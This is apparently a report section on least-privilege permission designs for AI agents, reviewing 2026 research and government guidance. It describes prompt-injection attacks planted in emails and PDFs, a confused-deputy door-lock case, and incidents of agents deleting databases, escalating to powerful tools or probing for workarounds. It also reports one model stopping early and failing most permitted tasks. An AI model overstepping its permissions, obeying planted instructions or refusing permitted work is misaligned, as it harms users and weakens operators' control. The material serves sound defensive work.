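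AISI investigated its own test and Anthropic investigated its own model, and they worked closely together. Both have asked METR for an independent review. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers its four incidents, runs for an initial eight weeks and gives METR access to employees and records. METR was still reviewing the AISI incident when Järviniemi and colleagues published their findings. METR also runs agents in its own tests, and on 31 August it reported that an initial scan of those tests had found no evidence of attacks on third parties (METR, 2026).

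## Least-privilege designs for agents: how they work and what they cost

OpenAI and AISI both responded to their incidents by restricting what agents could reach during a test. A test has a known goal, so staff can work out the limits in advance. But an agent in an office may get a different kind of request every few minutes, and in 2026 several research groups worked on permissions that change with the task.

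### Why an agent's needs are hard to predict

A reviewer can read a phone app's code to check whether the app needs the camera. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no such code to review, because it in effect writes a new program for each request. The requests are also often vague: "Prepare the sales report" doesn't specify which tables hold the sales or who should receive the result.

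Some tools give an agent access to many others. A command line is a single entry in an agent's list of tools, but it can start any program that the agent's account may use. An operator who allows it allows all of those programs, but a coding agent is much less useful without it. Browsers pose a similar problem because the same mouse click can open a page or pay a bill, so a rule about clicks can't separate these actions. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a research system that checks the web requests the clicks produce, because those requests differ between the two actions.

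Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Suppose one agent may edit a shared spreadsheet of invoices, and another agent reads the spreadsheet and may approve payments. A reviewer could reasonably accept each permission, yet the agent that edits the spreadsheet can now influence what the company pays. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes mapping these links between agents. The map has an arrow from one agent to another if the second can read something the first can write, or if the two can exchange messages, provided that their permissions span enough of the organisation. The span of two permissions is

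*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1),

where *D* is the depth, in the organisation's hierarchy, of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and *F* is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. If only the company as a whole contains both resources, *D* is 0 and the span is at least 0.5. If one department contains both, *D* is at least 1 and the span is at most 0.25.

The formula therefore ranks every link between departments above every link within one. This suits a company that worries about leaks between departments. But the invoice and payment agents probably both work in finance, so a threshold that caught only company-wide links would miss the link between them. Parisel leaves the threshold to each organisation. The map shows only that influence is possible, so somebody still has to decide which links matter.

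### Measuring excess permission

The simplest measure of excess privilege is the share of an agent's permissions that it does not use. Suppose an agent that prepares a sales report is allowed to read ten database tables, write to one, and install database extensions. If it reads two tables and writes its report, it has used 3 of its 12 permissions, so 75% are excess.

This count gives the right to install an extension the same weight as the right to read one more table. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which includes changing settings or other people's permissions. These weights hardly change the agent's starting figure, but they change which fix looks best.

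| What the operator removes | Excess by count | Excess by weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 of 12 (75%) | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| The eight unused rights to read | 1 of 4 (25%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| The right to install extensions | 8 of 11 (73%) | 8 of 13 (62%) |

Removing the right to install extensions lowers the weighted total slightly more than removing all eight reading rights, although a simple count would favor removing the reading rights. Even a weight of 9 may be too low, since a carelessly written extension can provide a way to gain superuser rights. The weights also don't account for secrecy, so reading the payroll counts the same as reading a product list.

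Most published figures simply count permissions. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud services, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. They also describe an assistant whose broad GitHub access token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. To summarise one project's open issues, it needs only two read-only tools. About 95% of its tools are therefore excess for that task, and this figure doesn't include its unneeded access to other repositories. But an unused permission may still be necessary. For example, a company might not use its permission to restore backups for a year, then need it to recover from a serious data loss.

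Another way to study excess permission is to test whether agents use powerful tools when ordinary ones would suffice. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built 544 simulated tasks, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could do the job. They measured how often a model chose a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models tested did this in more than 30% of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did it in less than 10%.

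Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce their needless use of powerful tools. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, became much less willing to do harm after such training, but its needless use of these tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Operators therefore can't assume that a model that behaves well in other ways will use only the permissions it needs.

### Hiding risky tools until the task needs them

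An agent cannot misuse a tool it cannot call. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a method that withholds risky tools from an agent until the task requires them and a trustworthy step has authorised their use. The method needs a description of every tool that lists the conditions that must hold before it can run, the conditions it brings about, its level of risk and the authorisation it requires.

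Before each step, a program outside the model looks for the best chain of tools from the current situation to the user's goal. It gives each chain a score, and the lowest score wins:

score = number of steps + *λ* × total risk.

Read-only tools have a risk of 0, reversible changes have a risk of 1, and actions that are irreversible, are visible to outsiders or move money have a risk of 4. The operator chooses *λ*, which sets how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid risk. At *λ* = 2, one irreversible action counts as much as eight extra steps. The agent then sees only the next useful tool in the chain, and it sees a risky tool only once the authorisation is in place.

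For example, suppose a user asks an agent to reply to a colleague's email. The agent can search for the email, read it and draft a reply, but the tool for sending stays hidden until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If the user had asked only for a summary, the agent would never see the sending tool.

Iyer and Babu tested the method on 182 simulated tasks with about 100 tools. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looked attractive before anyone had authorised it, and the emails and files that the agent read contained planted instructions to use such tools. Their simulated agent was simple and obeyed every planted instruction if it could see the tool.

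| What the agent can see | Risky tools visible per step | The same, weighted by risk | Planted instructions that worked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26 | 95 | 100% | 100% |
| Ten tools that match the request's wording | 2.66 | 7.77 | 100% | 100% |
| The next useful tool, whatever its risk | 0.20 | 0.45 | 25% | 100% |
| The next useful tool, if authorised (*λ* = 2) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0% | 100% |
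| The next useful tool, if authorised (*λ* = 0.5) | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0% | 89% |

With *λ* at 0.5, the agent was shown the fewest risky tools but failed 11% of the tasks. The program gave risk too little weight to choose the longer, authorised route. It kept choosing a short chain that included a risky tool, then withheld that tool from the agent. Measures of excess permission can therefore improve while the agent becomes less useful.

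Seven real language models gave the same result on the 80 harder tasks. Planted instructions worked in 25% of trials when the program ignored risk and in none when it required authorisation. With authorisation required, the models still completed every task that needed a risky tool, but they processed about 17% more text on average.

The zero is less impressive than it looks because it follows from the design. The 25% also reflects how the benchmark was built, since Iyer and Babu put a risky shortcut in exactly 20 of the 80 tasks. When a harder test let the planted text forge the authorisation, the success rate returned to 25%. The method is therefore no more secure than the steps that grant authorisation.

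It also needs a correct list of dangerous functions. Two people labelled the tools and chose the higher risk when they disagreed, but each label covers a whole tool. If a database query tool were labelled read-only, the agent would always be able to see it, and with a superuser account the agent could use it to run programs on the server. A command line would get the highest label, but a single authorisation would then let the agent do anything the command line allows. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their labels also miss tools that become dangerous only in combination.

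### Short-lived permissions built from the request

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) starts from the user's request instead of a list of risks. An agent reads the request, documents and tool results as one stream of text, so text in a document can determine something that only the user should decide. The paper's system, IntentCap, issues leases, narrow permissions that expire after use or after a set time. It also fixes which source may fill in each part of a lease. The user's request supplies the goal, files and destinations, written procedures supply the steps, and the tool's description supplies the operation it offers. Results from earlier steps may supply only data.

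Suppose a user selects two PDFs and asks an agent to turn their tables into spreadsheets and create one new issue in a named repository. A language model drafts a lease that permits creating one issue there. Before anything happens, a fixed program checks that the repository's name came from the user and that the lease is no wider than the request. If hidden text in a PDF names a different repository, the model may draft a lease for that one, but the program will reject it because the name isn't in the user's request.

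The researchers replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four existing benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted none that it should have refused. It also covered all 3,813 legitimate actions in another set and passed 2,554 of 2,556 checks against the correct results. The researchers then tested whether the four sources needed separate treatment by merging them into one trusted source. With the sources merged, IntentCap accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94%.

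Zero errors on 3,746 events would mean that the true error rate was probably below 3/3,746, or 0.08%, only if the events were a random sample of independent attacks. They were recordings of known attacks, and a real attacker would adapt to the system. Zheng and colleagues leave three things to future work: adaptive attacks, complete attacks on a working agent, and the delay caused by the checks. Replaying correct actions also doesn't show how many tasks a live agent would finish, because a live agent makes mistakes and has to recover from them.

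IntentCap has an advantage over hiding tools by risk because it does not need a ranking of dangerous functions. It does need tool descriptions that reveal what each tool can do, and requests specific enough to set a limit. The user who asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" did not say which branches. Under a strict reading of that request, the agent would have had to ask before deleting anything on the shared server, but a generous reading would have allowed the deletion that happened.

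### Permissions that widen and narrow during planning

Parkinson and colleagues want the agent to see what its permissions cost so that it can choose a plan that needs fewer of them. In their design, called elastic least privilege, an agent starts with a small baseline of permissions. It can borrow others from a wider set that its owner has approved in advance. Some combinations are forbidden whatever the circumstances. Each loan is a lease of limited length, for example 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing, and the agent pays for it by the minute from a budget that slowly refills. The cost per minute is

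*s* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …),

with one term for each borrowed permission. Here *w* is the weight of 1, 3 or 9 from the sales example, and *h* rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier *s* rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. One such combination is text from strangers, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change outside systems. If the agent has had one of these three, *s* is 1.5, and if it has had two, *s* is 3. The system refuses the last one however large the budget.

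In the researchers' example, a coding agent has to repair a project that no longer builds. It has a budget of 600 units, which refills by 5 units a minute. Because the agent has already read public bug reports, which strangers can write, permission to read the code uses 1.5 units a minute. The agent spends six minutes finding the fault, borrows permission to write for another six, and then returns both permissions, having used 93 units. Borrowing both at the start for 20 minutes would have used 240.

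In another example, a planted instruction tells the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent requests access to one private repository after another and obtains eight before its remaining budget is too small for the next. The system then sends the owner a single request covering 22 repositories, which would look odd for an agent meant to be summarising bug reports. When the budget runs out, the agent loses access to all eight, having held each for 11 to 18 minutes. Its attempts to publish fail throughout. They fail even after it loses access to the private code, because it may still have that code in its working memory.

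Both examples come from a short simulation with numbers the researchers chose, so there is no measured rate of attacks stopped or tasks completed. The researchers do prove that, however the agent behaves, it can use at most 900 units in an hour (the initial 600 plus 300 from refills) unless the owner approves more. That is enough to hold 15 reading permissions for the whole hour if each uses units at the lowest possible rate. The cap limits the agent's access but not the harm it can do, since it can leak a file in seconds.

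The design needs a weight for every operation and correct labels for sensitive data and outside connections. It also assumes that the agent gets all its authority through the system that issues the leases, which the researchers call their most demanding assumption. The PocketOS agent found its token in a file, so a lease system would not have assigned the token a weight and could not have revoked it.

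Agents might ignore the costs assigned to tools, even if those costs are accurate. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested this with eight models on the 544 tasks that Yang and colleagues had built. They labeled each tool with its permission type and a cost from 1 to 10, but nothing enforced the labels. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, and a second call would have worked.

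The labels cut the rate at which Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, chose a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones from 38.4% to 19.1%. But mostly the model just waited longer, and it still used a powerful tool at some point in 73.0% of tasks, compared with 77.2% without labels. The researchers then added an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before moving to a stronger one. With both the labels and the instruction, the model used a powerful tool in 39.3% of tasks and completed 51.1% without one, up from 18.8%. Its overall completion rate fell from 96.0% to 90.4%.

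As a control, the researchers labeled the tools with typical response times, in the same format as the permission labels. These labels did not reduce the early use of powerful tools in any model, so the effect of the permission labels came from their content. The permission weights could be rough. In a smaller test with two models, most of the effect remained when 30% of the weights were random. This is encouraging for operators, who will never agree on exact weights.

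### Mandatory access control

Mandatory access control is an older approach that limits what programs may do through a central set of rules they cannot change. Ji, Wu and colleagues adapted it to agents in a system called SEAgent, which they describe in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026).

To use SEAgent, an operator first labels every tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, and how private and trustworthy its results are. Agents and reference databases get labels too. While the agents work on a request, SEAgent records which agents and tools have passed information to each other. Before each tool call, it checks this record against its rules and allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. One rule blocks an agent from making sensitive changes once information from an unchecked outside source has reached it.

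In one example from the research, a household has a browser agent from an unverified source and a trusted agent that controls the front door. The browser agent has no access to the lock, but it can ask the trusted agent to open the door, which makes the trusted agent a confused deputy. SEAgent blocks the request because it originated with an unverified agent.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. Attacks on SEAgent also failed every time on an extended version of another benchmark, InjecAgent.

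The effect on ordinary work is less clear. Ji and colleagues rewrote 214 tasks from the benchmark API-Bank as single requests. SEAgent did better than the unprotected agent on tasks with one tool (74.73% correct against 70.33%) and on tasks with three or more, but worse on tasks with two (71.34% against 79.27%). It raised only two false alarms. In the original multi-turn version, SEAgent also had to use its memory system, which selects what to carry over from earlier turns. There it scored 50.00% on two-tool tasks, against 74.39% for the unprotected agent. The researchers call the average difference across all tasks modest, but a 24-point drop matters to a user whose tasks usually need two tools.

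They also report that groups of agents reached their goals more often with SEAgent. However, they did not label the tools or enforce the rules in that experiment, so it doesn't show whether the rules have drawbacks.

SEAgent allows any action that no rule matches, so a dangerous function that nobody anticipated stays available. Saltzer and Schroeder advised the opposite, which is to deny access by default. Ji and colleagues also assume that agents exceed their permissions only when an attacker prompts them, but no attacker was involved in the o1 test, the Replit deletion or OpenAI's message boards. The published rules would probably have let the Replit agent delete the database, because it was reacting to results from that database and not to an outside source. An operator who foresaw this could add a rule that asks the user before any deletion.

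When SEAgent prompts the user about an action, the user can permanently allow that pattern, and the exception then takes priority over other rules. This avoids many repeated prompts, but an agent's permissions can grow as the user adds exceptions, even if each one is reasonable.

### Official guidance in 2026

Governments have warned about this gradual growth. The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) jointly with two agencies from the United States and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Offers Guide for Careful Agentic AI Adoption*, it lists excessive system permissions, or "privilege creep", among the risks. When CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the guidance on 1 May, it also named privilege escalation, in which a program gains more permissions than it should have.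 The guidance advises organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, such as dropping processes of little value, which can avoid the need to give an agent any permissions.

Singapore hosted an international meeting on AI safety the same month, and the resulting consensus report had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included least privilege among ten principles for managing agents and divided the work as follows:

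- Developers of agents should tie permissions to the current task and not to the agent's lasting identity, and rule out some actions altogether. They should also check each tool request before it runs and limit how often an agent can make requests, so that attempts to gain more access become noticeable.
- Deployers, meaning the organisations that use the agents, should adapt these limits to their own setting and require fresh authorisation for anything beyond them. They should not let agents run with wide access to the host machine.
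- Cloud platforms should supply isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks.

The Singapore recommendations also call for whoever controls the product to enforce the isolation. This helps when several companies share the blame for an incident. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, Cursor, PocketOS and Railway would each have had something to fix.

The contributors describe least privilege as a baseline requirement that no regulation yet enforces. Some national recommendations are more specific. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, for example, has told deployers not to let agents use administrator privileges. This rule is easy to check, but it would not cover every powerful function, such as PostgreSQL's role for running programs, which does not require an administrator account.

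### When limits block the task

Permission limits will sometimes be wrong and stop an agent from finishing legitimate work. In *ImpossibleBench* and in OpenAI's tests of July 2026, agents with tasks they could not complete often looked for unintended workarounds. Tight permissions could therefore encourage the probing they are meant to contain.

Results from the 544 tool-choice tasks give this objection some support. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 tasks, in another 13 after one ordinary tool had failed, and in another 35 after two had failed. In the later experiment with labels, Parkinson and colleagues also ran the tasks without errors. The small model Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of the error-free tasks, but chose one too early in 56.6% of tasks with errors.

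But these were temporary errors that had nothing to do with permissions. An agent has good reason to try another tool when a service is unavailable, whereas a refusal indicates a limit, so agents may react to the two quite differently. The tests of the four designs can't settle this, because none of them measured probing. Iyer and Babu's models could only choose from the tools they were given, Zheng and colleagues replayed recorded events, the elastic design exists only as a simulation, and Ji and colleagues assumed that agents do not overstep without an attacker.

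Even if limits cause more probing, they may still reduce harm. Suppose agents look for another route in 10% of runs and succeed half the time, so that 5% of runs end in unwanted access. If tighter limits raise probing to 30% of runs but only a tenth of those attempts succeed, unwanted access falls to 3% of runs. The argument is weaker when many agents share a service, as at OpenAI, because all of them can then use a route that one agent finds.

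Operators can also give a blocked agent something to do other than probe, such as a clear way to ask for more access. In the elastic design, a refusal includes the reason and any alternative that would use less of the budget, and a request that exceeds the budget goes to the owner. If Iyer and Babu's program finds no trusted way to get an authorisation, it keeps the risky tool hidden and reports that the user is needed. The weak point is that the person answering may approve requests out of habit. Parkinson and colleagues suggest grouping requests and explaining them from the system's own records rather than from the agent's account, which an attacker may have influenced.

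Asking a person doesn't help when nobody is there to answer, as some of OpenAI's agents noted in July. The agent then needs permission to stop and report that it could not finish. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped and reported failure in most of the labelling experiment's tasks, even without labels or instructions to do so. It tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and reported them, often adding that it had deliberately not used the powerful tools. It used a powerful tool in only 7.9% of tasks, but it completed only 19.9% of all tasks. A second call to any ordinary tool would have worked.

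Without any labels, the instruction about least privilege and retrying raised Claude's completion rate to 32.0% and cut its use of powerful tools to 2.0%. GPT-5.2 completed 73.7% of tasks instead of 66.9%, and its use of powerful tools fell from 16.0% to 4.8%. The instruction made both models safer and more useful because it covered what to do after a failure as well as what to avoid. Two other models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, completed slightly fewer tasks with the instruction.

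Training can reward the same behaviour. Yang and colleagues gave their models the most reward for finishing with ordinary tools and penalised early use of powerful ones. A failed run could still earn partial credit if the model had tried the ordinary tools and not escalated. OpenAI's faulty training tasks had done the opposite. After Yang and colleagues' training, Qwen3-8B's needless use of powerful tools fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on three general tests barely changed.

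Rewarding a model too much for failing could teach it to give up early. These experiments don't test for that well because an ordinary tool could always complete the task. A fuller test would also include tasks that require a powerful tool and tasks that are impossible. It would give the agent a working way to request access, and would record whether the agent requests it, stops, or looks for another way to get it.
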